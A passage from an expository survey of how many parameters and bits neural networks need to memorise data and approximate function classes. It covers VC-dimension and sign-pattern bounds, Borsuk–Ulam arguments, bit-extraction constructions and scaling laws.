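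No fixed-size formula can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Divide the cube into K cells with a width of order ε^(1/α), and in each cell place a bump slightly higher than ε that points either up or down. This gives 2^K functions, all Hölder with the required constant if the cell width is chosen suitably. Any two of them have opposite bumps in at least one cell, so they differ by more than 2ε there and no single setting can be within ε of both. The formula needs at least 2^K settings, and so at least K bits, where K is of order ε^(−n/α). Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov published this estimate in 1959 as a result about the entropy of the class, which is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within ε.

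The bits can make a parameter larger or more precise. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* that if a network has a fixed size and Hölder activations, which can't jump, the logarithm of its largest parameter must grow at this same rate.

Cheng, Wang and Wang built their networks in exact arithmetic for several targets. For the function ½·sin(πx₁)·cos(πx₂), the stored integer had the following lengths:

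| Tolerance | Cells | Plain packing, n + 3 neurons (bits) | Digit catalogue, n + 1 neurons (bits) | Stored differences, n + 1 neurons (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2,704 | 16,222 | 30,834 | 6,289 |
| 1/32 | 41,209 | 329,670 | 631,770 | 95,699 |
| 1/128 | 649,636 | 6,496,358 | 12,544,008 | 1,508,426 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of four multiplies the number of cells by about 16, as the formula predicts for n = 2 and α = 1. At the smallest tolerance in the table, a network with three hidden neurons that uses the digit catalogue contains an integer of about 3.8 million decimal digits.

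This target has a one-line formula, but the construction uses as many bits for it as for the most irregular function with the same limits on size and steepness. The optimality result covers only that worst case. Functions with several derivatives can in principle be approximated with far fewer bits, but these networks can't achieve this reduction because their output is constant on each cell.

### Counting parameters and counting bits

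Universal formulas show that the number of parameters alone does not measure how complex a model is. The network with n + 1 hidden neurons can reproduce any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite. Boué uses his example to criticise the common practice of judging a model's complexity by counting parameters, which resembles statistical criteria that penalise a model for each parameter. His formula would receive the smallest possible penalty, although it copies the data without compressing it. He recommends measures based on the length of the shortest description, which would include the digits of α.

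He also reproduces 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, by storing them in about 230 decimal digits of α. From the 96th day on, the formula's predictions are random, because the digits that determine them are unrelated to the index.

The bit-budget inequality applies to all of these formulas because it depends only on the number of settings, regardless of how the formula uses them. The earlier limits on fixed-size ReLU and tanh networks still hold, even with unlimited precision.

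For an ordinary model, the bit budget is often the weaker of the two limits. In the example with 600,000 image scores, a locally Lipschitz model needs at least 600,000 parameters to have any chance of fitting a random target exactly. The bit budget requires only about 62,300 64-bit parameters to fit every target to one part in a hundred. A model close to that minimum would have to encode nearly ten independent scores in each parameter.

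## How many parameters it takes to memorise labelled examples

Many training sets record a category for each input instead of a real-valued score. In the simplest case each label is yes or no, and a model memorises N examples if its output is positive for every "yes" and zero or negative for every "no". Its output for any other input can be anything, even if that input barely differs from an example. N inputs have only 2^N possible labellings, so the measure-zero arguments don't apply to this finite set of targets.

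Matching signs is also much easier than matching values. With two inputs, the possible pairs of outputs form a plane, and each of the four labellings corresponds to one quadrant. A model with one parameter w and outputs cos w and sin w traces a circle around the origin. The circle passes through all four quadrants, so the model can produce every labelling, even though it misses almost every pair of values. To find out how many parameters yes/no labels require, we have to count labellings.

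### Counting sign patterns

The line y = a + bx on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 has the outputs a, a + b and a + 2b. Each output is zero along a line in the plane of the parameters a and b, and these three lines cut the plane into six sectors. No output changes sign within a sector, so the model can produce only six of the eight possible labellings. It can't produce + − + or − + −, because a straight line changes sign at most once. With 100 inputs, there are 200 sectors but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings.

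If the outputs are polynomials of higher degree in the parameters, the boundaries are curved and the regions are harder to count. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, found a general limit. With W parameters and N outputs of degree at most D, where N is at least W, the number of sign patterns is at most

(4eDN/W)^W, where e ≈ 2.718.

Suppose a model has 10 parameters, its outputs are cubic in them, and there are 100 inputs. The bound is (4e · 3 · 100/10)¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵, so the model can produce at most one in 93,000 of the labellings. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses a sharper version, 2(2e · 3 · 100/10)¹⁰, which lowers the limit to about 2.7 × 10²², or one in 48 million.

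For a fixed W, the bound grows like a power of N, while the number of labellings doubles with every new example. In the cubic case, the sharper bound first falls below 2^N at N = 70, so the model can't produce every labelling of (shatter) any set of 70 inputs. Its VC dimension, the size of the largest set it can shatter, is therefore at most 69. With more parameters, the limit stays close to seven inputs per parameter, so the number of parameters a cubic model needs to shatter N inputs is proportional to N.

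A ReLU network's output is not a single polynomial in its weights, because each neuron switches between two formulas. Bartlett and colleagues therefore work one layer at a time. For a given set of inputs, they divide parameter space into regions within which each first-layer neuron stays either on or off for each input. Within one region, the sums entering the second layer are polynomials in the weights, so the sharper bound limits how many regions the second layer adds. They repeat this step for each layer up to the output. They conclude that a network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W, and they construct networks that reach order W·L·log(W/L). Weights near the input add more to the upper bound than weights near the output, because they affect the regions in every later layer.

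Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W², whatever its depth. So a ReLU network that shatters N inputs needs at least order √N parameters, far fewer than the N needed to fit arbitrary real outputs.

### One set of inputs or every set

The VC dimension depends only on the most favourable arrangement of inputs. A model that shatters one set of N inputs may fail on most others, so memorising whatever data happen to arrive can take many more parameters. For yes/no labels and ReLU networks, the requirements are:

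| What the network has to memorise | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Every labelling of some set of N inputs | order √N |
| Every labelling of every well-separated set of N inputs | order √N, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Every labelling of every set of N inputs in general position | at least (N − 1)/2 |

Inputs are in general position if they avoid special coincidences, such as three points on one line. For example, a model with three parameters can label points in the plane "yes" on one side of a straight line and "no" on the other. It shatters the corners of any triangle, meaning that it can fit every possible labelling of them. But if three points lie on a line, the model can't give the middle one a different label from the outer two. *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* proposes a measure that disregards failures caused by such coincidences. It is the largest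 N for which the shattered sets are dense, meaning that a very slight movement of the inputs can turn any set of N inputs into a shattered one.

*Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proves that, for certain classes of analytic functions with W parameters, there are sets of 2W + 2 inputs that the model can't shatter (fit under every assignment of two labels), even if every input moves a little. These sets fill a region with positive volume, so requiring inputs to be in general position doesn't exclude them all. Such a model therefore needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to shatter every set of N inputs in general position. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) states the same bound for networks with piecewise polynomial activation functions, such as the ReLU.

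The bound does not hold for every formula. The two-parameter family c·sin(ωx) cannot fit every labelling of any five equally spaced points, but it can fit every labelling of any set that satisfies the condition in Kronecker's theorem, and such sets of N points are dense for every N. According to Yarotsky, Sontag's functions are closely related to the Pfaffian functions, which do not include the sine on an unlimited range.

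### From 2N + n parameters to N^(2/3)

A simple network comes within a constant factor of Sontag's bound. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2N + n parameters can fit any labels on N distinct inputs, where n is the input dimension (cited in Yang and Yang, 2026, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*).

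To build such a network, we first choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions. This takes n numbers, which all the neurons share. We then choose N biases so that the first input along that direction activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. Finally, we set the N output weights in the same order. This works because each neuron can correct the output at the first input that activates it without changing the output at earlier inputs.

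For example, suppose three inputs have the positions 1, 2 and 3 and the labels 5, 0 and 7. The neurons ReLU(z), ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(z − 2) with output weights 5, −10 and 12 give 5 at the first position, 10 − 10 = 0 at the second and 15 − 20 + 12 = 7 at the third. The same direction and biases work for any real labels, and only the output weights change.

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reviews several networks with fewer neurons. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that about N/n neurons with a step activation can memorise yes/no labels on N inputs in general position, but each neuron has n weights, so the network still has about N parameters. Guang-Bin Huang later used two hidden layers to reduce the number of neurons to order √N, but two layers of that size have about N connections between them.

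*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gave the first construction with fewer than order N parameters. It avoids Sontag's bound by assuming that the largest distance between two inputs is at most Δ times the smallest. For a fixed input dimension and number of classes, order N^(2/3) + log Δ parameters are then enough to memorise N labelled examples, even if every layer has only three neurons.

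This assumption is very mild because the bound depends on the logarithm of Δ. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two different images can't be arbitrarily close. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, Park and colleagues calculate that Δ is below 2¹⁷ and that 0.7 million parameters are enough to memorise which of 1,000 categories each photograph belongs to. N^(2/3) is only 10,000 for a million images, but at this size the other factors in the bound cancel most of the saving from using N^(2/3) instead of N. For another collection, with 15.8 million labelled image regions, they calculate that 4.5 million parameters are enough.

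In their experiments, deep networks often memorised more than shallow ones with a similar number of parameters. But among networks that fitted the training data about equally well, the shallow and wide ones often did better on new data.

### Storing labels in binary digits

Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters to about √N with bit extraction, in which a few weights store long strings of binary digits and the network's layers decode them. Bartlett and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the network only has to fit every possible labelling of one convenient set of inputs.

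Suppose that the inputs are the cells of a table with p rows and q columns, and that each cell has a yes/no label. We write the labels in each row as the binary digits of a single number b between 0 and 1. For a given cell, the network selects the number for its row, decodes the digits one at a time, and outputs the digit for its column. Two ReLUs are enough to find the first digit:

first digit = ReLU(2^q(b − ½) + 1) − ReLU(2^q(b − ½)).

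This difference is 1 if b is at least ½ and 0 if b is at most ½ − 1/2^q. A number with q binary digits can't lie between ½ − 1/2^q and ½. Subtracting the first digit from 2b then leaves a number made of the remaining digits, and the next layers repeat the process. For example, 0.101 in binary is 0.625 in decimal. Its first digit is 1, and 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25, which is 0.01 in binary.

Bartlett and colleagues use a few more neurons per digit, and their network has p + 32q + 2 parameters. With p = 3,200 rows and q = 100 columns, it shatters 320,000 inputs with 6,402 parameters. Only the 3,200 row numbers depend on the labels. Each holds 100 bits, so together they hold exactly one bit per label, as the bit budget requires.

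In a real data set, the inputs don't lie in a known table, so the network also has to store where they are. Vardi and colleagues assume that all the inputs lie within a bounded distance of the origin and that any two are at least δ apart. Their construction has three stages:

1. Project the inputs onto a line and stretch it until any two are at least 2 apart. No two positions then have the same whole part.
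2. Sort the examples by position and divide them into blocks. For each block, write the whole parts of the positions one after another to form an integer u, and do the same with the labels to form an integer w. A piecewise linear function that is constant on each block gives the u and w for the block that contains the input.
3. Decode u and w together, one example at a time. When the decoded position matches the input, output the label decoded with it.

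In decimal digits, for example, a block containing the positions 23, 31 and 38 with the labels 0, 7 and 2 has u = 233138 and w = 072. For an input at position 31.4, the network decodes 23, which doesn't match, and then 31, which does, so it outputs the second label, 7.

With B blocks, the piecewise linear function needs about B parameters. Each block holds N/B examples, so the decoding takes N/B rounds, and each round needs its own group of about log N layers. The total number of parameters therefore grows like B + (N/B) log N, which is smallest when B is about √(N log N). Vardi and colleagues use this many blocks, so a million examples would form about 4,500 blocks of 220. The whole network has width 12, and the number of parameters is of order √(N log N) if the number of classes and 1/δ grow no faster than a power of N.

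Bounds on the VC dimension imply that shattering even a single set of N points takes at least order √N parameters. Memorising every well-separated set of N points takes at most a logarithmic factor more.

### Precision and depth

The construction needs very precise weights. Projecting a million inputs onto a line can shrink some distances by a factor of more than a trillion (N²), so each stored position takes at least 40 bits. A weight that stores a block of 220 positions therefore needs at least 8,800 bits, while computers ordinarily use 32 or 64 bits for a number.

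Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with N^(1−ε) parameters, for any ε between 0 and ½, needs about N^ε bits per parameter to memorise N examples. They also construct networks that match this bound up to logarithmic factors. With 64-bit parameters, a fixed architecture needs at least 15,625 parameters to memorise every possible set of yes/no labels for a million inputs.

The fixed-size formulas that approximate every function can keep all their information in one parameter, but a ReLU network needs at least about √N parameters to memorise N examples, however many bits each parameter stores. Bartlett and colleagues explain this limit by counting how often the output must change. As a number with m binary digits increases from its smallest value to its largest, its last digit switches between 0 and 1 about 2^m times. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers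 has at most about (CW/L)^L straight pieces, where C is a constant. The network can therefore decode the last digit only if m is at most of order L·log(W/L). The sine and whole-part functions have no such limit because they have infinitely many waves or steps.

Shallow networks can decode only short strings, so they need more parameters. Vardi and colleagues show that a network of depth L needs about N/L parameters to memorise N examples, up to logarithmic factors, for any L up to √N. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters needed is smaller than N by at most a logarithmic factor. Networks made only of step neurons gain almost nothing from depth, since with W parameters their VC dimension is of order W·log W however many layers they have.

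Yang and Yang worked out the trade-off between width and depth more precisely. Let m now be the width of the network. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 with a fixed input dimension, separation δ and C classes, they construct networks for which

m²L²·log m is at most of order N·(log(1/δ) + log C).

If 1/δ and C grow no faster than powers of N, this makes m·L about √N, apart from logarithms. A million examples could take width 10 and depth 100, or width 100 and depth 10. The number of parameters is about m²L, so the deeper network has about 10,000 parameters and the wider one about 100,000. (These figures leave out constant factors, which are considerable.)

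The wider networks decode several examples from a block at once. Each extra example roughly doubles the width and halves the depth, because a step that reads r bits has to distinguish 2^r intervals. Yang and Yang also prove that m²L² must be at least of order N·log C/(log N + log C). For suitable widths, the construction is therefore optimal up to a constant factor if the number of classes C grows like a power of N, and up to a logarithmic factor if C is fixed.

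Both papers leave open whether gradient descent can find networks like these. Yang and Yang add that the stored strings may be sensitive to numerical errors.

### When memorisation needs order N parameters again

Bit extraction works because each label fits into a few digits. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, the covering argument applies again, and a ReLU network with fewer than N parameters fails to fit almost every list of N labels. Yang and Yang conclude that on the order of N parameters are necessary and sufficient to fit real labels exactly, however far apart the inputs are. Siegel notes that on the order of N parameters are needed whenever the set of possible labels is infinite, so they are also needed if the labels can be any whole numbers.

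Memorising real-valued labels approximately takes far fewer parameters than memorising them exactly. To fit labels to within an error of ε, Vardi and colleagues divide the interval of possible labels into about 1/ε short pieces and treat each piece as a class. The number of parameters grows in proportion to log(1/ε), because halving the error adds one binary digit to each stored label. Since the network grows as ε shrinks, this is consistent with the result that a ReLU network of fixed size with too few parameters has a minimum error above zero for almost every target.

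Order N parameters also become necessary, even for yes/no labels, when inputs can be extremely close together. Siegel proves that if a ReLU network memorises every set of N inputs with separation δ, and δ is below e^(−cN) for a certain constant c, then it has at least N/6 parameters. The proof again counts sign patterns:

- Take T evenly spaced positions between 0 and 1, where T is enormous. Choose N/2 pairs of neighbouring positions and label each pair "yes" then "no". There are roughly T^(N/2) ways to choose the pairs, if we ignore factors that don't depend on T.
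- For any one setting of its weights, the network's output changes sign a limited number of times, so that setting can serve only a limited number of these choices. The network must therefore produce about T^(N/2) different sign patterns on the T positions.
- By Warren's bound, it produces at most about T^W patterns. The factors left out of the two counts can be exponential in N², so T itself has to be exponential in N before the powers of T outweigh them. W must then be at least a fixed fraction of N, and keeping track of the factors gives N/6.

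Yang and Yang cover the range in between. For C classes, their lower bound on m²L is of order log(1/δ) + √(N·log C), until this sum reaches N. Making δ ten times smaller can therefore raise the minimum number of parameters by a constant amount. For a million images with ImageNet's pixel format, the base-2 logarithm of 1/δ is at most about 17, while √N is 1,000, so the separation δ barely affects this bound.

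## How many parameters it takes to approximate a whole class of functions

Approximating a function is harder than memorising labelled examples, because the output has to be close to the target everywhere. One architecture should also work for many targets, so we fix a class of functions and judge the architecture by the target it approximates worst.

The usual class consists of functions on the n-dimensional unit cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order s all lie between −1 and 1. The derivatives of order s may jump, so for s = 1 the functions can have corners. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) constructs a ReLU network that can approximate any function in the class to within ε using about ε^(−n/s)·log(1/ε) parameters. The construction divides the cube into cells of width h and replaces the function in each cell with a Taylor polynomial of degree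 s − 1, which gives an error of order h^s. To keep the error within ε, the cells can have a width of order ε^(1/s), so the cube contains about ε^(−n/s) of them. The logarithmic factor comes from the layers that approximate multiplication.

With n = 10 inputs, s = 1 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, ε^(−n/s) is 10¹⁰. Whether a model can reach that tolerance with far fewer parameters depends on whether their values may jump when the target function changes slightly.

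### A grid of bumps

To see why approximating the class takes many parameters, suppose n = 10 and s = 1, and divide each side of the cube into five equal pieces. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells of width 0.2. In each cell we place a tent that is 0.1 high at the centre and falls with slope 1 to zero at the cell's boundary. Each tent can point up or down independently, and every combination gives a function in the class.

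If a model approximates all these functions with an error below 0.1, its output at each centre has the same sign as the tent there. The model can therefore produce every pattern of signs on 9,765,625 points. By the sign-pattern bounds for memorisation, a ReLU network needs at least on the order of 3,125 parameters to do this, which is the square root of the number of points.

For general s, a bump of width h can have height of order h^s, because its s-th derivative is about its height divided by h^s. Bumps of height ε therefore have width of order ε^(1/s), and about ε^(−n/s) of them fit into the cube. The sign-pattern argument then gives a lower bound of order ε^(−n/(2s)) on the number of parameters a ReLU network needs, which is the square root of the number the Taylor construction uses.

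### The Borsuk–Ulam theorem

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology that Karol Borsuk published in 1933, closes this gap for models whose parameters depend continuously on the target. According to the theorem, if a continuous rule assigns W numbers to every point of a sphere in (W + 1)-dimensional space, some two opposite points receive the same numbers. The sphere is a circle for W = 1 and the surface of a ball for W = 2. For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, there are always two opposite places with the same temperature and pressure.

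To prove this for a circle, we take the number assigned to each point minus the number assigned to the opposite point. This difference changes sign when we move halfway round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere on the way.

*Optimal nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) uses the theorem to bound the number of parameters. Suppose a model has W parameters and each target f is made of W + 1 tents. Each tent's height can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, but at least one height must be exactly −0.1 or 0.1. The possible lists of heights form the surface of a cube in (W + 1)-dimensional space. We can deform this surface continuously into a sphere while keeping opposite points opposite. Reversing the sign of every height turns f into −f, so f and −f correspond to opposite points on the sphere.

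If the parameters depend continuously on the target, some pair of targets f and −f has the same parameters and therefore the same output. At the centre of a full-height tent, one of these targets is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, so the shared output must be off by at least 0.1 for one of them.

Since the grid holds 9,765,625 tents, a model with continuously chosen parameters needs at least 9,765,625 parameters to bring its largest error below 0.1. In general, such a model needs at least a constant times ε^(−n/s) parameters to reach an error of ε, so the Taylor construction is nearly optimal. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk remove the construction's logarithmic factor in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) by letting all the cells share the layers that evaluate the polynomials.

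However, the constants are large in ten dimensions. A simple model that stores the target's value at the centre of each cell needs cells of width 0.02, because the target can change by up to 0.01 along each of the ten coordinates between the centre and a corner. The model therefore needs 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, parameters. The estimate of 10¹⁰ lies between this figure and the lower bound of about 10⁷.

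The proof doesn't depend on how the model turns its parameters into a function, and *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) states the theorem for an arbitrary map from parameters to outputs. The bound therefore covers every activation function and the universal formulas of fixed size. A formula can approximate the entire class with a single adjustable number only if that number varies discontinuously with the target function.

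### Nonlinear widths

The nonlinear width of a class is the smallest worst-case error that any method with W parameters can achieve on it. The definition has to restrict the method, because without restrictions the width of every compact class is zero, even for W = 1 (Bensalah, Nouy and Soffo, 2025, *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks*). DeVore and colleagues required both the choice of parameters and the map from parameters to functions to be continuous, which makes the width of order W^(−s/n) for the class above.

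The same rate holds when we measure errors and derivatives by averages instead of maximum values. The proof is harder because a single tall bump contributes little to an average. In *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, Siegel (2024) solves this problem by using more than twice as many bumps as parameters. He first chooses a (W + 1)-dimensional space of height lists in which every list except the all-zero one has at most W zeros. A random space has this property with probability one. He then raises every height that exceeds a small threshold to the full height, while keeping the heights continuous. At most W bumps stay below full height, so more than half of them contribute fully to the average error.

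Continuity is a weak requirement. A continuous rule for choosing parameters can change them enormously when the target changes slightly, and *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) criticises the definition because continuity does not ensure the numerical stability that computation requires. A stricter definition requires both the map from target to parameters and the map from parameters to approximation to be Lipschitz.

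*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) shows that a stable method can come close to the best rate. The method stores the target's values at N reference points. If the target's slope is at most L, each stored value limits how high and how low the target can be elsewhere. At each point, the formula takes the midpoint between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

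Suppose that L = 1 and a function of one variable equals 0 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 it must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the formula returns the midpoint, 0.3. A ReLU network with on the order of N nonzero parameters and log N layers computes the formula exactly. With suitably spaced points and no noise, the network's error is of order N^(−1/n). This exponent is the best possible for continuously chosen parameters when s = 1.

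### Packing a second grid into the weights

The best parameters for a target often do jump. Suppose that a model can produce one bump at any position, and that the target has two bumps far apart, with heights 1.01 and 1. The smallest average squared error comes from matching the taller bump. If the other bump grows to 1.02, the best position jumps across to it, although the target has barely changed. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, in *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces*, prove a general result of this kind for average errors. For any constant, every continuous rule for choosing a network has some target on which its error exceeds the smallest possible error by more than that constant. (Their targets can be arbitrarily large functions.)

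Allowing jumps can greatly reduce the number of parameters. Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, first proved a modest gain, a factor logarithmic in the network's size, for functions of one variable. A year later he found a much larger one. The construction in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) uses two grids and works as follows for s = 1:

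1. Divide the cube into about W coarse cells. Store the target's values at the corners and interpolate between them.
2. Divide each coarse cell into many fine cells and round the remaining error at their corners to multiples of a small step. If the step is large enough, values at neighbouring corners differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps.
3. Write these differences as the base-3 digits of a single weight, with one such weight for each coarse cell.
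4. For a given input, select the weight for its coarse cell and pass it through a deep, narrow network that reads one digit after another and reconstructs the correction.

Reading D digits takes about D layers of fixed width, so it adds about D parameters. Because all the coarse cells share these layers, D can be as large as W while the total number of parameters stays of order W. The fine grid then has about W² cells, and the error falls to order W^(−2/n). Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the construction to every s by storing Taylor coefficients instead of values. The number of parameters is then of order ε^(−n/(2s)), which matches the lower bound from sign patterns.

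For ten inputs, s = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the two approaches compare as follows, up to constants:

| | Continuous choice | Discontinuous choice in a deep ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| Layers | a few | 10⁵ |
| Bits per target-dependent parameter | a few | 10⁵ |

Both store about 10¹⁰ bits in total, as the bit budget requires.

Networks can also achieve an error that falls like W^(−p) with p between s/n and 2s/n, but their depth must grow roughly like W^(pn/s − 1). ReLU networks can't achieve a p above 2s/n. For networks that use the logistic function, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk rule out only values above 4s/n, leaving open whether these networks can do better than ReLU networks. If a network can use both the ReLU and a sine, the error can fall exponentially in √W, with all the information about the target stored in a single weight.

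### Why the saving is fragile

Each weight in the deep construction has to be accurate to about 100,000 base-3 digits, but a 64-bit number holds only about 40. Changing a weight by one millionth generally alters nearly every digit after about the twelfth, which changes the output over most of a coarse cell. Conversely, an arbitrarily small change in the target can move a weight by a third, because if a value of the target crosses a rounding threshold, the weight's first digit may change by one.

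Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect such networks to be hard to train by gradient methods, and a simple argument supports this. Suppose the activation function is smooth and training always starts from the same weights and runs for a fixed number of steps. Each gradient step depends continuously on the target and the current weights, so the final weights depend continuously on the target. The Borsuk–Ulam bound therefore applies, and training can't reach error ε on some target in the class unless the network has on the order of ε^(−n/s) parameters. The argument doesn't cover the ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

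Yarotsky was more hopeful in a 2018 paper, which points out that very deep, narrow networks resemble the residual networks used for image recognition, which can have hundreds of layers. But this similarity in how the layers are arranged does not show that trained networks store strings of digits in their weights.

### Exchanging width for precision

Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how far more precise or larger parameters can replace neurons when the depth is fixed. They use a specially designed activation function that combines a triangular wave with an exponential and has a slope of at most 1. For targets that satisfy the Hölder condition with exponent α, a network of width m with B bits per parameter can achieve an average error of order

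(m²B)^(−α/n).

This holds for every width of at least 2n + 3 and every B of at least 2. A layer has about m² weights, so the network has m²B bits in total, up to a constant factor. No activation function achieves a better order.

With n = 10, α = 1 and an error of 0.1, m²B has to be about 10¹⁰ if we ignore constants. The designer could choose a width of about 71,000 with 2-bit parameters, 12,500 with 64-bit parameters, or 23 with about 19 million bits per parameter. In the 2-bit networks every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

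The magnitude of the parameters can replace precision in the same way. If no parameter exceeds T in absolute value, the error is of order (m²·log(emT))^(−α/n), where e ≈ 2.718. Because the error depends on T only through its logarithm, keeping the same error with half as many weights in a layer requires roughly squaring the largest weight when T is already very large.

In ReLU networks, more precise parameters can't make up indefinitely for having fewer of them. At a fixed depth, the worst-case error is at least of order (m²·log(em))^(−α/n), even with unlimited precision. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, once each parameter has a large enough constant times log m bits, adding more bits doesn't improve the rate.

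Li and colleagues also consider learning from N noisy examples. The best mean squared error that any method can guarantee is of order N^(−2α/(2α + n)). Their networks achieve it with any combination of width and precision for which m²B is of order N^(n/(2α + n)). For ten inputs and α = 1, the error falls like N^(−1/6), so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many examples. These results assume that training finds nearly the smallest possible error on the examples, which gradient descent may not do.

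### Targets built from simpler parts

These counts apply to the worst function in a very large class. The functions people want to predict are unlikely to have ten million bumps that each point up or down independently.

Many functions of ten inputs are compositions of functions with fewer inputs. Suppose nine two-input functions, each with slopes of at most 1, combine ten inputs in a tree. Errors do not grow as they pass through the tree, so approximating each part to within 0.1/9 keeps the total error within 0.1. Each part then takes about 90² = 8,100 parameters and the whole tree about 73,000, up to constants, compared with 10¹⁰ for a general function. The lower bound for general functions doesn't apply because most patterns of bumps on the ten-dimensional grid don't have this structure.

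A network that predicts a physical system has to approximate a map from the system's initial state, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point, to its whole later course. If all we know about this map is that it is Lipschitz, standard architectures may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε to approximate it within error ε. *Neural Network Approximation and Structural Complexity of Semilinear PDEs with Lower Bounds* (Schaeffer, 2026) shows that the form of the system's equations can reduce this growth to a power of 1/ε.

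Over short periods, we can calculate the solutions of these equations by repeating one update until it converges. The only nonlinear part of the update is a fixed law that acts separately at each point. One small network can compute this law, and the model reuses the network's parameters at every point, time and repetition. If the law is a polynomial, as in the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, the network needs on the order of log(1/ε) parameters. Otherwise it needs about ε^(−1/s), up to logarithms and for the usual measures of error, where s is the number of derivatives that the least smooth step in the law's formula has.

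The model also needs trainable weights for the frequencies that represent the state, and their number depends on how smooth the solutions are. In Schaeffer's example of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, the network for the law has a few hundred parameters on a short time window, and most of the model's trainable parameters are frequency weights.

The targets may also vary in only a few ways. In an example from Bensalah and colleagues, every target is a combination of three fixed functions, with coefficients t, 5t³ − 4t and a polynomial of degree ten in t. A linear method needs three parameters to represent all these targets exactly. A nonlinear method needs only t, which is the first coefficient and depends continuously on the target.

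### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The inputs may also occupy only a small part of the cube. If they all lie on a smooth surface of dimension r, only the cells that meet the surface matter, and there are about ε^(−r/s) of them. With r = 2, s = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 100 cells, compared with 10¹⁰ for the full ten-dimensional cube.

Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for functions with slope at most L on general spaces. They count the points on which a class of functions can produce every pattern of high and low values with a gap of order ε. That number must be at least of order (L/ε)^r, where r is the dimension of the space that contains the data, and their formula achieves this order.

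Some claims about low-dimensional data are weaker than they appear. In 2022, Anastasis Kratsios and Léonie Papon used deep networks with discontinuously chosen weights to keep the number of parameters from growing exponentially with the dimension on curved surfaces. *Riemannian Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that their guarantee covers only a fixed data set on the surface, not the points in between.

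### Data dimension and scaling laws

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the dimension of the data explains neural scaling laws, in which the loss of well-trained networks falls roughly as a power of the parameter count when data are plentiful. They treat a network as a function made of linear pieces on an r-dimensional surface. With W pieces, each has a width of order W^(−1/r). If the target is smooth, the error on a piece is of order the width squared, so the squared error is of order W^(−4/r). They therefore predict an exponent of 4/r, which corresponds to the continuous rate with s = 2. If training produced weights like those in Yarotsky's deep networks, the exponent could be as large as 8/r.

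Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks with random weights, which let them vary the dimension of the problem. The measured exponents agreed with the theory. A similar law should hold for the number of training examples, and Yasaman Bahri and colleagues found related evidence for this in 2021. Adding noise to images, which raises their dimension, changed the exponent a lot, while merging the categories into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect.

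The evidence from language models is much less clear. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls like W^(−0.076), which would imply a dimension of about 53. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different formula in 2022, in which the loss approaches a positive constant instead of zero, and obtained an exponent of 0.34, which would imply a dimension of about 12. The theory can't be tested precisely on language models while the implied dimension depends so heavily on the fitted formula. Text also consists of discrete symbols, so it isn't obvious that a smooth surface describes it well.

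A power law can also arise without any geometry. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the loss remaining after the model learns the first K skills is proportional to K^(−a). If each skill takes a similar number of parameters, the loss of a model with W parameters falls like W^(−a), where a depends on how often the skills are needed and not on the dimension of the data.

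## What gradient descent can reach with fewer parameters than target dimensions

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem limits what a model with few parameters can learn in a fixed number of smooth training steps. In his 2024 paper on two-parameter models, Yarotsky instead asks which targets gradient descent can reach if it runs forever.

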